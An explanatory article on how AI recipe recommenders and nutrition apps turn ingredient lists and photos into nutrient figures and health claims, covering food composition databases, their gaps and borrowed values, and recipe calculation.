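# AI recommendations of healthy recipes: nutrient data, accuracy and health claims

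## How an AI system gets from a recipe to a health claim

A recipe recommender is software that selects or writes recipes or meal plans for a user. Many current products aim partly at health. They count the calories and nutrients in a dish, grade it, fit it to the user's age, weight or goal, and sometimes describe how it will affect the user's body. Diet apps have done the counting for some twenty years, using a table of foods and a search box. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and often images and generate answers, can now do the other steps too for anyone who types a question or photographs a plate. A single reply can include a dinner suggestion, its iron content, a description of it as healthy and a claim that it will help with tiredness.

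Those are different kinds of statement, and evidence that supports one of them may do nothing for the next.

### From ingredients to a claim

A lentil and spinach stew for two might use 160 g of dried lentils and 60 g of raw spinach. A food composition database lists the amount of each nutrient in a standard weight of each food, usually 100 g. It will typically give about 6.5 mg of iron for dried lentils and 2.7 mg for raw spinach. The lentils therefore contribute 10.4 mg and the spinach 1.6 mg, for a total of 12 mg, or 6 mg a bowl, ignoring the onion, the oil and any losses in cooking. "Contains 6 mg of iron" is a claim about the stew's chemical composition, which a laboratory can check by analysing a cooked portion.

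A recipe "scores well" if it gets a good score or grade from a nutrient profile model, a published rule that rates foods by their nutrient content. One example is Nutri-Score, the A-to-E label on food packets in France and several other European countries. Anyone with the nutrient amounts and the rule can recalculate the score. The stew would probably do well on fibre and saturated fat, but Nutri-Score doesn't count iron, so a dish with hardly any iron could get the same grade.

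Whether a recipe suits someone depends on the person. The usual standard is a reference intake, the daily amount of a nutrient that a scientific body judges enough for nearly all healthy people of a given age and sex. For iron, the US National Academies recommend 18 mg a day for a 30-year-old woman and 8 mg for a man of the same age, so the same bowl of lentil stew provides a third of her recommended intake and three quarters of his. A person with haemochromatosis, an inherited condition in which the body absorbs and stores too much iron, does not need the extra iron. A person allergic to lentils should not eat the stew.

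App makers choose the nutrient targets that recipes are judged against. Google starts the protein target in its Health app at 1.2 to 1.4 g per kilogram of body weight, while the National Academies' long-standing recommendation for adults is 0.8 g. For someone who weighs 70 kg, the two work out to 84 to 98 g and 56 g a day. A dinner with 25 g of protein supplies nearly half of the lowest target but only about a quarter of the highest. The lower recommendation aims to cover basic needs, and people who recommend more usually have muscle or appetite in mind, so neither is a mistake. But the claim "a good source of protein for you" can be true or doubtful depending on which target the developer picked.

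"Prevents anaemia" is a claim about disease, and even a careful calculation of the iron in the lentils cannot establish it. Anaemia is a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Too little iron is a common cause, but so are blood loss, a lack of vitamin B12, malaria and inherited blood disorders. The body absorbs only part of the iron in food, and less from plants than from meat. A woman could therefore eat the stew every week and stay anaemic. Software that goes from "6 mg of iron" to "prevents anaemia" has produced a computed benefit, a health effect inferred by calculation from a food's contents and not observed in people who ate the food.

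### What observing people involves

The cheapest way to find out whether a food affects health is an observational study. Researchers record what people choose to eat and compare their health, often over years. If people who eat lentils have less anaemia, lentils may be the reason, but these people may also smoke less, earn more or see a doctor sooner. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured.

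A randomised trial assigns people by chance to eat lentils or some other meal. With enough participants, the two groups are alike in everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the food. But diet trials are hard to run because people can see what they are eating, they drift back to their old habits, and a disease may take longer to appear than anyone will fund.

Many trials therefore measure a biomarker, a sign in the body that researchers can track over weeks. For iron, this is usually ferritin, a blood protein that reflects how much iron the body has stored. A rise in ferritin after two months of eating lentils would be much better evidence than a calculation from a nutrient table. It would still not show fewer cases of anaemia, partly because ferritin also rises with inflammation.

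### Three ways to get the nutrient figures

All of this starts from the nutrient amounts, and software has three ways of filling them in.

| Design | What identifies the food | Where the weight comes from | Where the nutrient figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | The user, by search or barcode | The user | A stored record |
| Estimation by a model | The model, from text or a photo | The recipe text, or the model's guess | The model generates them |
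| Hybrid | The model | The recipe text, or a guess the user can correct | A stored record that the software retrieves |

Google's developer documentation for its Health API, which lets other apps write to a user's health log, describes two ways to record food. An app can log an "identified food", in which case Google's service copies the calories and nutrients from a database record, as in the example of an apple with 95 kcal and 4.4 g of fibre. Or the app can log an "anonymous food" and supply the numbers itself, as in the example of a grilled chicken breast with 165 kcal and 31 g of protein. Google recommends the first method because it reduces errors. With the second, the 165 kcal could have come from a packet, a laboratory or a model's guess, but it would look as reliable in the log as the apple's 95 kcal. In Google's sample response, the field for the recording method is set to "UNKNOWN".

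Photo apps work by estimation. In the best known, Cal AI, the user photographs a meal and machine learning models estimate its calories and macronutrients (protein, carbohydrate and fat) without manual entry, according to The Next Web's *MyFitnessPal acquires Cal AI, the viral calorie-tracking app built by teens*. PYMNTS's *AI Finally Solves the Food Tracking Problem Wearables Ignored* describes a smaller app, CalCam, which uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model to identify the meal and generate the whole nutrient breakdown from one picture. A general chatbot with no search or connected database does much the same when someone pastes in the stew recipe and asks about iron. It may well answer correctly, since the iron content of lentils appears often in the text it learned from, but there is no record to check when a figure looks odd.

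Cronometer, a nutrition-tracking app, uses a hybrid of image recognition and database lookup. According to Cronometer's *Photo Logging a meal*, the software identifies the ingredients in a photo, then takes their nutrient values from the NCC database, a research-grade table from the University of Minnesota's Nutrition Coordinating Center. This is a form of retrieval, in which a model fetches records from a database or guideline and answers from them. The app also suggests ingredients that a camera tends to miss, such as butter on toast or oil from the pan, and shows both whole-wheat and gluten-free bread when it cannot tell which is in the photo. The user reviews the list before saving it.

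With retrieval, a system no longer has to guess the nutrient values, but it still has to guess what the food is and how much it weighs. If a hybrid system judges the lentils in the stew at 200 g when the cook used 160 g, it will overstate the iron at 7.3 mg a bowl, even if its nutrient table is accurate. Cronometer's tips are mostly about judging weight. It suggests putting a fork or a coin in the picture for scale or, better, photographing the plate on a kitchen scale with the weight showing. It also suggests photographing a written recipe, which largely avoids the problem because the recipe already lists the weights.

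Product descriptions do not always make clear how a system gets its nutrient figures. Fddb, a German food diary, explains in *How accurate is the calculation of calories and nutritional values* that its photo feature estimates ingredients, portion sizes and "the resulting calories and nutritional values". This could describe a model that generates every figure or one that multiplies estimated portions by values from Fddb's own table, so a buyer has to ask which it is.

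### Who offers these systems, and to how many people

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI opened a separate health area in ChatGPT to a small group of early users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) listed the services these users could connect. MyFitnessPal would supply nutrition advice and recipes, Weight Watchers would supply meal ideas for people on GLP-1 drugs (appetite-reducing injections), and Instacart would turn a meal plan into a shopping list. Users could also add their medical records.

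MyFitnessPal, a food-tracking app founded in 2005, launched its ChatGPT app the same day, for both the health area and ordinary chats. When a user mentions a goal such as losing weight, the app asks for their age, sex, weight, height and activity level. It then gives a daily calorie target, a suggested split of macronutrients and matching recipes, which the user can filter by allergen, disliked foods and cooking time. MyFitnessPal (2026) calls this "evidence-based nutrition guidance" but cites no study. The phrase is fair enough for the calorie target, because the standard formulas for energy needs are based on measurements of people, but it would be a stretch to apply it to the effect of any particular recipe on health.

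OpenAI found that among people with access to ChatGPT's health area, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of meal planning, where someone looking for recipes may want the chatbot to take a food allergy into account. So when the company opened the feature to US adults on 23 July, including those on the free plan, it let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. ChatGPT can now consider a lab result or a list of medicines when someone asks for a dinner idea.

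The way health data reaches ChatGPT has also changed since January. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, which dates from after September 2026, users can directly connect Apple Health, US medical records, and the health companies One Medical and Function Health. Data from MyFitnessPal's food log reaches ChatGPT through Apple Health on an iPhone, and the data that gets through varies by app and by nutrient or other measure. A missing iron figure may therefore mean only that one app did not pass it to the next.

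MyFitnessPal has meanwhile been acquiring companies that use the other designs. Bloomberg Law's *MyFitnessPal to Offer AI Meal Plans After Quietly Buying Startup* (2025) reported that the company had bought Intent, whose software builds meal plans from a recipe database using allergens, calorie targets, preferences and household size. On 2 March 2026, MyFitnessPal announced that it had bought Cal AI. The photo app remains a separate product but now has access to MyFitnessPal's food database, which moves it from pure estimation towards a hybrid. Later that year, MyFitnessPal added an AI Coach to its own app. According to Wareable, the coach uses logged meals and remaining targets to suggest what to eat next, and only paying subscribers can use it.

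Google's Health Coach, built on its Gemini models, left preview in May 2026. *Google Health Coach is coming to New Zealand* (Charlston, 2026) mentions nutritional analysis of meal photos among the coach's features. The coach also writes meal plans and picks healthy options from a photographed menu. Google offers it in 37 markets to subscribers who own a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch.

The numbers that go with these launches come almost entirely from the companies. OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT health questions in January, and over 300 million in July. These figures cover all health questions, and the share about recipes is unknown. MyFitnessPal reports 280 million members, more than 20 million foods and 2,000 recipes. It points to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users as its new audience, but that figure includes everyone who could use its ChatGPT app, whether or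 not they do. Fitt Insider's *MyFitnessPal Acquires Food Tracking App Cal AI* (2026) quotes a more modest outside estimate, from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, of roughly 900,000 downloads and $13 million in revenue a month. Sources all repeat the figure of 15 million downloads for Cal AI but differ on its yearly revenue. Benesch (2026), the law firm that advised the buyer, gives "over $30 million", while Rehfeldt (2026), in *MyFitnessPal Acquires Rival AI Nutrition-Tracking App*, gives more than $40 million in sales. The audience is plainly large, but nobody has published how many people cook what the software suggests.

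Some of the output now reaches clinics. In November 2026 MyFitnessPal opened early access to a free portal where doctors, dietitians and coaches can view the food logs their clients choose to share. According to Health Data Management's *MyFitnessPal opens early access to a dashboard for professionals reviewing nutrition logs* (2026), the portal's averages leave out days without an entry. That is better than counting them as days of fasting, but if a client logs only on weekdays, the average will reflect only their weekday diet.

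The makers avoid claims about disease in their product descriptions. OpenAI describes its health feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Google says the Coach "isn't intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any medical condition", and Cal AI tells users in its store listing to treat its recommendations as suggestions. Despite these disclaimers, a user whose connected records include a low haemoglobin result can still ask ChatGPT whether the lentil stew would help, and the model will write some answer.

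## Choosing a nutrient database and checking its values

A recommender that looks up nutrients can only be as accurate as the table it uses. Some entries in a food composition database are measurements, while others are sums, estimates from a similar food, or copies of another country's figures. Most apps don't show which is which, so the iron figures for the lentils and the spinach in the lentil stew both look like measurements.

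### How a value gets into the table

One bag of lentils cannot represent every variety, farm and harvest, so to measure a food's nutrients, researchers collect several samples, remove anything inedible and send the rest to a laboratory. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), whose figures most other food databases draw on, used to blend the samples of a food before analysing them. This produced a usable average but lost the differences between samples, according to USDA's *FoodData Central Foundation Foods Documentation* (2024). For its newer records, USDA analyses samples separately and publishes each result, along with details such as where and when its staff bought the food.

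Some nutrient values are calculated even when a laboratory has analysed the food. Chemists usually estimate protein by measuring nitrogen and multiplying it by a conversion factor, which is 6.25 if no better one exists for that food. Carbohydrate is whatever remains of 100 g of food after subtracting water, protein, fat, ash and alcohol, so it includes fibre and any error in the other measurements. Energy is usually calculated as 4 kcal per gram of protein and carbohydrate plus 9 kcal per gram of fat. For example, 100 g of dried lentils with 10 g of water, 25 g of protein, 1 g of fat and 3 g of ash would have 61 g of carbohydrate and 353 kcal.

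USDA also has specific energy factors for particular foods. Its *FoodData Central FAQ* gives an example in which the general factors yield 85 kcal and the specific ones 77 kcal for the same food. An app that uses whichever figure it finds first can make some foods look about 10% higher in calories than others only because their calories were calculated differently.

Analysing every nutrient in every food is too expensive, so compilers fill many gaps by imputation, which means estimating a missing value from related ones. In a poster from about 2008, USDA gave the example of sugar in frozen blueberries, which it had not measured. It had measured 10.0 g of sugar per 100 g in raw blueberries. Frozen blueberries hold a little more water, so they contain 13.4 g of solids per 100 g, compared with 15.7 g in raw ones. If sugar makes up the same share of the solids in both, frozen blueberries contain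 10.0 × 13.4 ÷ 15.7 = 8.5 g of sugar per 100 g. This estimate is sensible because freezing does not destroy sugar. The poster also gives a bolder estimate, which applies the average choline content of four species of raw fish to other species.

These estimates were common. About 300,000 values in USDA's main table then had a code for their origin, and about 200,000 of those did not come from laboratory analysis. Many were harmless, including the roughly 19% that were zeros based on biology, such as the fibre in meat, and the 15% calculated from other nutrients. But 15% came from a similar food, and for another 15%, USDA staff used a product's ingredient list and a few known nutrients to work out its probable recipe, then calculated the remaining values from that. Imputed values can be close to the truth, but a user who sees "8.5 g" cannot tell that nobody measured it.

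Some values in a nutrient database are primary data, which the database measured in a laboratory for itself, and others are secondary data, which it took from other databases or publications. The NCC table behind Cronometer's photo feature has few missing values because its staff fill the gaps. According to NCC's *Imputation Procedures*, they estimate a value, for instance from a similar food, when they cannot find one in USDA's table or the literature. So if two apps agree on the iron in lentils, both may have copied the same USDA figure. Their agreement is good evidence that the figure is right only if each database analysed its own lentils.

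### The five kinds of data in FoodData Central

Developers in many countries start with FoodData Central, USDA's free website and download service. It holds five collections of data, which USDA built for different purposes and calls "data types" in *FoodData Central About Us*.

| Data type | Foods covered | Where the figures come from | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Foods | Basic foods such as dried lentils and raw beets | Laboratory analysis, with results for individual samples | Usually April and October |
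| SR Legacy | 7,793 raw, cooked and packaged foods | Analysis, imputation and published literature | Final release in April 2018 |
| FNDDS (Food and Nutrient Database for Dietary Studies) | Foods and drinks that people report in the US diet survey | Foundation Foods and SR Legacy | With each survey cycle |
| Branded Foods | Packaged products | Nutrition labels, supplied by the food industry | Monthly |
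| Experimental Foods | Foods that researchers grew or studied under special conditions | Individual research projects | As USDA adds studies |

Foundation Foods has the best evidence behind each number, but it covers far fewer foods than SR Legacy and often only some of their nutrients. SR Legacy is much broader but will never include a product launched after 2018. FNDDS is useful for dishes as people eat them. Every food in it has a value for all 65 nutrients the survey tracks, which is convenient for software, though USDA imputed some of the values. Branded Foods is the right choice when the cook uses a particular brand of sauce. USDA warns that Experimental Foods may not suit diet planning, so a recommender should exclude it from searches, or a search for soybeans could return data on a crop from a test plot.

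A developer therefore has to choose an order of preference. For a home recipe, it makes sense to use a Foundation Foods value where one exists, then SR Legacy, and to use Branded Foods only for branded products. The software should also store the data type with each number, because the types differ in ways that affect the arithmetic. For example, Foundation Foods lists some dried beans on a 0% moisture basis, as if they contained no water. Beans from a shop might contain 10% water, so applying that record to 160 g of them would overstate every nutrient by about 11%.

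In October 2020, USDA replaced the energy (calorie) field in Foundation Foods with two new ones, which give calories calculated with the general and the specific factors, but kept the old field for the other data types. A program that looks only for the old field may find no calorie value for a high-calorie food in Foundation Foods.

### National tables and how much they borrow

A recommender for users outside the United States has good reason to use a local table, because countries add different vitamins to flour and milk, grow different crop varieties and sell different cuts of meat. But national tables vary widely in what they cover. Vergères, Bochud and colleagues (2024) report in *The future backbone of nutritional science* that the Swiss table covers about 1,100 foods and 40 nutrients, the German one 15,000 foods and 140 nutrients, and the French one 3,200 foods and 70 nutrients. Italy's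 has slightly fewer foods than Switzerland's but about 120 nutrients. The Swiss table has no separate figures for omega-3 fats, vitamin K or copper, so an app that advises Swiss users on omega-3 has to get its figures from abroad.

Local tables may consist largely of foreign data. Meneses Quelal (2026), in *Nutritional Variation Among Foods Included in an Ecuadorian Food Composition Database*, traced the source of the data for 996 foods in a table that an Ecuadorian university published for the country's population. Product labels supplied 37.3% of the records, a Central American table 34.7% and USDA 19.9%. Only 3.7% came from the earlier table of traditional foods from Cuenca, in southern Ecuador. An Ecuadorian user who chooses this table over USDA's will therefore still get USDA values for some foods.

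Ecuador is not unusual. *The state of food composition databases* (Brinkley, Gallo-Franco and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 databases from 110 countries. Only 11 relied entirely on their own laboratory data, while 42 relied entirely on borrowed values and 44 mixed the two, so 85% used at least some borrowed values. Larger databases tended to borrow more. Those with only borrowed values averaged 3,614 foods, those with a mixture 1,988, and those with only their own measurements 488. A few very large databases raise the first two averages, but without them both are still around 1,400, nearly three times the average for databases with only their own measurements. A long food list is therefore a reason to check where the values came from.

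The databases also share few components. Brinkley and colleagues found just 38 that appeared in at least ten databases. These were seven basic measures (water, ash, energy, fibre, carbohydrate, fat and protein), 19 minerals and 12 vitamins. Only a third of the databases covered more than 100 components. An app advertised as tracking 80 nutrients in many countries must be filling in many of the values from other sources.

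Many tables are also old. Of the 97 databases whose dates the reviewers could compare, 38 (39%) had never been updated, and another 11 had gone more than ten years without an update. Among static tables, such as printed books and PDFs, 61% had never been updated, compared with 20% of databases with a web interface. An old value may still be fairly accurate for raw carrots but probably not for breakfast cereal, because manufacturers change their recipes and the vitamins they add.

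In the review, only 32% of the databases let software fetch data automatically, and only 49% stated how others may use the data. A developer who finds the ideal regional table may therefore have to enter it by hand without knowing whether this is legal.

Several of the reviewers work for the Periodic Table of Food Initiative, which runs one of the databases they praise and promotes new laboratory measurements. That may explain why they warn so strongly about borrowed data, although it does not affect the counts. They did not test whether any database's values were accurate. Their closest evidence on error is research they cite from the late 1990s, which found that estimates of nutrient intake from one diet could differ by 20 to 45% depending on the database. With a 45% difference, one app could report 6 mg of iron for a bowl of stew and another 8.7 mg for the same recipe.

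### Packaged foods, user entries and plant compounds

Branded food databases take their values from product labels. A US label must list calories and 14 nutrients, including sodium, iron and potassium but not magnesium, zinc, folate or vitamin K. Manufacturers may add these but usually have no reason to. US rules also allow a product to contain up to 20% more calories or sodium than its label states. Label data are therefore good enough for comparing the salt in two tins of soup but nearly useless for comparing their magnesium.

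Completeness varies widely in the Ecuadorian table. Meneses Quelal checked each food for values of 19 common nutrients and found a full set for 82.1% of vegetables, 1.0% of snacks and none of the 111 drinks. The table gave energy for 99.9% of all foods and folate for 46.6%. Missing values are thus most common among the packaged foods that many people eat every day.

Products also disappear or change. In USDA's database for school meals, manufacturers' records are updated monthly and give the date when a company discontinued an item, according to USDA's *CN2026.08 Release Notes* (2026). A recommender that downloads branded data only once will keep suggesting discontinued products and using outdated salt values for reformulated ones.

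MyFitnessPal's database combines packaged products with entries that users create. It has 20 million foods, more than 2,500 times as many as SR Legacy, and nobody has analysed that many in a laboratory. Much of the difference must come from branded products, restaurant dishes and duplicate entries. A user who copies a yoghurt label may enter only the calories, or may enter the figures for a 150 g pot as if they were for 100 g, which overstates them by 50%. If ten people have entered the same yoghurt, software can take the median calorie value and get a reasonable estimate, but it can't do the same for calcium if all ten left that field empty. The number of entries is a good guide to how likely a user is to find a product, but it doesn't show how many records anyone has checked.

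Some developers of recommenders also want to count bioactive compounds, substances that are not essential nutrients but may affect health, such as the flavonoids in tea and berries. General tables cover few of these compounds. Nine in ten of the databases that Brinkley and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 550 components, while FooDB, a Canadian database of the chemicals in food, had 70,926. The Periodic Table of Food Initiative had 24,721, all of which it measured itself. Phenol-Explorer covers one family, the polyphenols, and reports the lowest, highest and average amounts from published laboratory results.

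FooDB is large because it combines its own data with data from other sources and includes compounds that scientists expect to find in a food but have not measured there. This helps chemists decide what to look for and attracts researchers who use computers to predict anti-cancer foods. But a recipe recommender needs amounts per 100 g, which a list of 300 compounds in an apple does not provide.

### When a blank becomes a zero

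SR Legacy covers 7,793 foods and 149 nutrients and other components, which makes about 1.16 million possible values. The database contains 644,125 of these, or 55%. USDA (2018) warns that a missing value does not mean the value is zero. Software can easily get this wrong because a missing nutrient has no row in the data file, and a program that adds up the vitamin C in a recipe will often treat the missing row as 0.

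Treating blank values as zeros can cause large errors. USDA's *FoodData Central Inventory and Update Log* lists raw Brussels sprouts as a new Foundation Foods record in April 2024, but USDA didn't add the vitamin C and folate values until April 2025. SR Legacy gives about 85 mg of vitamin C per 100 g, more than the 75 mg a day that the US National Academies recommend for women. During that year, an app that preferred the newer record and made this mistake would have counted Brussels sprouts as having no vitamin C.

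Counting a missing value as zero makes a recipe look better than it is when the nutrient is one the user needs to limit. For example, someone with advanced kidney disease may need to limit potassium. If the potassium content of a sauce is missing and the software counts it as zero, the sauce looks safe but could harm them. This is more serious than underestimating vitamin C, which only makes the user miss a good recipe.

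Databases also contain several kinds of legitimate zeros. Plants contain practically no cholesterol, so compilers enter zero without measuring it. In other cases, a laboratory has tested for a nutrient and found less than its instruments can reliably measure. USDA stores such a result in Foundation Foods as 0, puts the limit, say 0.03, in a separate field, and uses zero when it calculates averages. This hardly matters for one food because the true amount is tiny, whereas the true amount behind a missing value could be anything.

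The safest approach is to leave missing values blank, as Meneses Quelal did with the Ecuadorian table. A recipe total is then a minimum. If seven of a stew's eight ingredients have a vitamin K value and those values add up to 90 µg, the app can show "at least 90 µg, with one ingredient missing". For a nutrient with an upper limit, the app should not call the dish suitable until it has the missing value. Estimating that value from a similar food is also reasonable if the app marks it as an estimate.

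Gaps in a nutrient database do the most harm to people who often eat the missing foods. Brinkley and colleagues cite a count of 97 foods commonly eaten in Hawaii that are missing from FNDDS, including poi (taro paste) and pohole (fern shoots). Nutritionists have to substitute the closest food in the database. Software does the same or, worse, leaves the ingredient out of the total. Either way, the app's figures are least reliable for people who eat traditional Hawaiian food, and the app may steer them towards recipes with better data.

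The problem is larger in poorer countries. High-income and upper-middle-income countries created 77% of the databases in the review, and those from Africa and Central America contain mostly borrowed values. Joyce, Caswell and colleagues (2026), in *Digital and Technology-Enabled Approaches in Dietary Assessment*, note that thousands of edible wild and indigenous plants, insects and animals have no composition data. Brinkley and colleagues estimate that USDA's main tables and the United Nations' food composition collection together hold about 120,000 food samples but cover only 767 species. Adding more entries for well-covered foods, such as American chicken breast, will not fill these gaps.

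### How much one food varies

Even a carefully calculated average can be wrong for the food someone eats. Apples picked from the same tree at the same time have differed more than twofold in many micronutrients. Plant compounds can vary far more, including flavan-3-ols (also called flavanols), which are bioactive compounds in tea, apples and cocoa. Tea contains 10 to 330 mg of flavan-3-ols per 100 g, according to *Biomarker-estimated flavan-3-ol intake is associated with lower blood pressure* (Ottaviani, Britten and colleagues, 2020), so a database with one figure for tea gives a single point in a 33-fold range.

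*Reliance on self-reports and estimated food composition data in nutrition research* (Ottaviani, Sagi-Kiss and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects estimates of people's diets. It uses data from 18,684 participants in EPIC-Norfolk, a long-running British health study that recruited adults aged 40 to 79 in the 1990s. Each participant gave a urine sample, had their blood pressure measured and was interviewed about everything they had eaten in the previous 24 hours. The researchers studied flavan-3-ols as a group, one flavan-3-ol called (–)-epicatechin, and nitrate, which is common in vegetables and can lower blood pressure.

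The researchers calculated each person's intake three times from the same list of foods, using the lowest published content for each food, then the average, then the highest. The table gives the median intake, with half the participants above it and half below.

| Compound | Median intake at lowest content (mg a day) | At average content | At highest content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flavan-3-ols | 48 | 120 | 329 |
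| (–)-Epicatechin | 1.5 | 19 | 33 (probably a misprint) |
| Nitrate | 5.5 | 100 | 204 |

The published median of 33 mg for epicatechin cannot be right as it stands, because the paper gives 65 to 100 mg as the range for the middle half of participants, and the median must fall within that range. The rows for flavan-3-ols and nitrate are clear enough. The same day's food could have contained anywhere from 48 to 329 mg of flavan-3-ols, about a sevenfold difference, and the range for nitrate was wider still. The paper estimates that people misreporting what they eat adds an error of 2 to 25%, which is small by comparison.

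The lowest and highest figures are extremes, since nobody eats only foods at one end of the range. So the researchers also ran 10,000 simulations, each giving every participant a random intake between the minimum and maximum that their diet allowed. They found that the data could not even rank people reliably, which is all that many nutrition studies need. Depending on the random draw, the same person with the same diet could land in the bottom or the top fifth of consumers.

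The team then checked the usual method, food interviews combined with average database values, against biomarkers in urine. For flavanols, these are substances the body makes when it breaks the compounds down. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 if two rankings match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated), was 0.16 for epicatechin, 0.06 for flavan-3-ols and –0.05 for nitrate. Only 20 to 30% of participants fell into the same fifth for intake by both methods, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

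Finally, the researchers repeated their simulations and each time compared the blood pressure of people with low and high estimated nitrate intakes, adjusting for age, weight, smoking and other factors. In one simulation, people with the highest intakes had systolic pressure 1.0 mmHg lower than those with the lowest (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.6). In another, it was 0.8 mmHg higher (0.2 to 1.4). Neither interval includes zero, so either result would have looked convincing in a journal. These were the extremes of 10,000 runs, which used the same foods and people and differed only in the assumed nitrate content.

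When measured with urine biomarkers, all three compounds were clearly associated with lower blood pressure. In the 2020 analysis of the same cohort, systolic pressure was 1.9 mmHg lower in men and 2.5 mmHg lower in women with high levels of the flavan-3-ol biomarker than in those with low levels. Over a median follow-up of about 19 years, the biomarker had no consistent link with heart disease or death. Both analyses are observational, so neither shows that the compounds caused the lower blood pressure.

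The databases may not be to blame for all of this. The simulations treated every value between the lowest and highest as equally likely, which exaggerates the spread because foods near the average are probably more common. The poor match with urine could also arise because people forget what they ate, absorb compounds differently and give samples at different times after a meal. The body also makes some nitrate itself, and the researchers had nitrate measurements for only 1,027 people.

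Javier Ottaviani and Hagen Schroeter, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, work for Mars, which sells cocoa products and has an interest in evidence that flavanols are good for people. Mars scientists also helped to develop the flavanol biomarkers recommended in the study over food databases. These ties matter when comparing the two methods, especially for flavanols. The basic point about variation is easier to trust, because it comes from published food measurements that anyone can look up and applies equally to nitrate.

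Ottaviani and colleagues think the problem extends to vitamins, minerals and fats, but they did not test this. It probably does, in a milder form, since the apples differed about twofold in minerals, while the teas differed 33-fold in flavanols. If lentils varied twofold in iron around an average of 6.5 mg per 100 g, they would range from 4.3 to 8.7 mg, and a bowl of the stew would contain 4.3 to 7.7 mg instead of 6 mg. For a woman who needs 18 mg a day, that is 24 to 43% of her requirement, so "a useful source of iron" would be true across that range, but "a third of your daily iron" would be too precise.

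Even the vaguer statement may not hold for flavanols. European regulators accept a claim about blood vessels for cocoa flavanols at 200 mg a day. Five cups of tea would supply that amount of flavan-3-ols by average database figures, but it would take at least 22 cups by the lowest figures. If an app adds up the flavanols in a recipe and tells the user they have reached 200 mg, the data cannot support that claim.

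Some of these errors cancel out over many meals, for example when a person buys different lentils every week. They don't cancel out for someone who always buys the same brand, or who eats mainly local grain in an area where the soil is low in selenium.

### What to check before using a record

The SR Legacy files include enough detail to find many weak values. USDA describes the fields in its guide to the files, and other good databases have similar ones.

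| Check | What to look at | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Source and derivation codes, and the number of the food the value came from | The value belongs to another food, a label or an estimated recipe |
| Date | When USDA added or last changed the value | The product or its added vitamins have changed since |
| Number of samples | Number of data points and standard error | Zero data points, or no standard error, which needs at least three |
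| Range | Minimum and maximum | No range, or one wide enough to change the advice |
| Missing fields | Whether the nutrient has a row in the file | The software has put in a 0 by itself |

A value that fails a check may still be usable. Older entries sometimes show zero data points because USDA calculated or imputed the values, and USDA recorded many of these details only from 2001 onwards. The sugar value for frozen blueberries, for example, would fail the first check but is still a good number. A weak value needs a better source only if the weakness affects the decision. A rough estimate of vitamin E in a garnish can stay unless the app is about to recommend the dish for its vitamin E.

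Units are also worth checking. Folate is a common source of error because the body absorbs the synthetic form, folic acid, better than the natural one. USDA therefore counts each microgram of folic acid in fortified food as 1.7 µg of "dietary folate equivalents", so a cereal with 100 µg of added folic acid has 170 µg by that measure. An app that compares the 100 µg from one database with the 170 µg from another will find a difference that does not exist.

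Software can also catch impossible values. Meneses Quelal rejected negative amounts, foods with more than 100 g of protein, fat or carbohydrate per 100 g, and anything above 900 kcal per 100 g, which is the energy in pure fat. Meneses Quelal also looked for suspect values by comparing the stated calories with the total calculated from protein, fat and carbohydrate (4, 9 and 4 kcal per gram), although fibre and alcohol can cause legitimate differences. The method also removed a few isolated micronutrient values far out of line with the rest, such as 392 mg of iron in a single food.

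These tests are most useful when software has extracted the table from a document. Meneses Quelal's first attempt to read the Ecuadorian PDF produced 202 records, with figures that had probably shifted into the wrong column and 296 macronutrient values outside the plausible range. The second attempt used the exact position of each number on the page and produced 1,002 records, of which only six failed. Nearly half of the databases that Brinkley and colleagues reviewed exist only as static tables, so anyone who asks an AI model to convert one should expect similar errors. A column shift that puts the calcium figure under iron will not always produce an impossible number, so it is worth comparing a few dozen records with the original by eye.

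Developers need to record the version number of every nutrient database they download. In April 2024, USDA corrected the median selenium values for ten grains and flours in Foundation Foods, including brown and white rice. An app still using the earlier file has the old medians, and without a version number its developer won't know which recipes to recalculate.

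## Calculating the nutrients in a recipe

Few home-cooked dishes have their own database record, so software calculates their nutrients from the ingredients. It reads each line of the recipe, converts the amount to grams, finds a matching record in the food composition database, allows for cooking losses, adds up the nutrients and divides the total by the number of portions. Most errors arise when the software identifies the food and its state, such as dried or cooked, from a line like "200 g lentils".

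For each nutrient, the calculation is:

N = Σ (wᵢ ÷ 100) × cᵢ × rᵢ

N is the amount of the nutrient in the whole recipe, and Σ means adding up the amounts from every ingredient i. The ingredient's weight in grams is wᵢ, and its nutrient content per 100 g is cᵢ. The retention factor rᵢ is the share of the nutrient that remains after cooking, so it is 1 if none is lost. Dividing N by the number of portions gives the amount per portion. Dividing N by the cooked weight in grams and multiplying by 100 gives the amount per 100 g.

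The weight and the nutrient content must describe the food in the same state. A recipe that lists 200 g of dry lentils needs the record for dry lentils, even though they are eaten cooked.

### From the ingredient list to grams

For example, a soup made with 200 g of dry lentils, 300 g of fresh spinach, 400 g of tinned tomatoes, 30 g of olive oil, 6 g of salt and water weighs 1,600 g when cooked. It serves four, so a portion is 400 g.

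The software first parses each line, splitting it into an amount, a unit, a food and any words about the food's state or preparation. This recipe is easy because every amount except the water is in grams. "1 cup lentils, cooked" is much harder, since it could mean a cup measured before or after boiling. The two weigh almost the same, at 192 g dry and 198 g boiled, but the dry cup has 678 kcal, according to *Lentils, raw, 1 cup*, a page from the US hospital group University Hospitals, and the boiled cup has 230 kcal. "Salt to taste" and "oil for frying" have no amount, and a parser that skips them leaves out most of the sodium or a large part of the calories.

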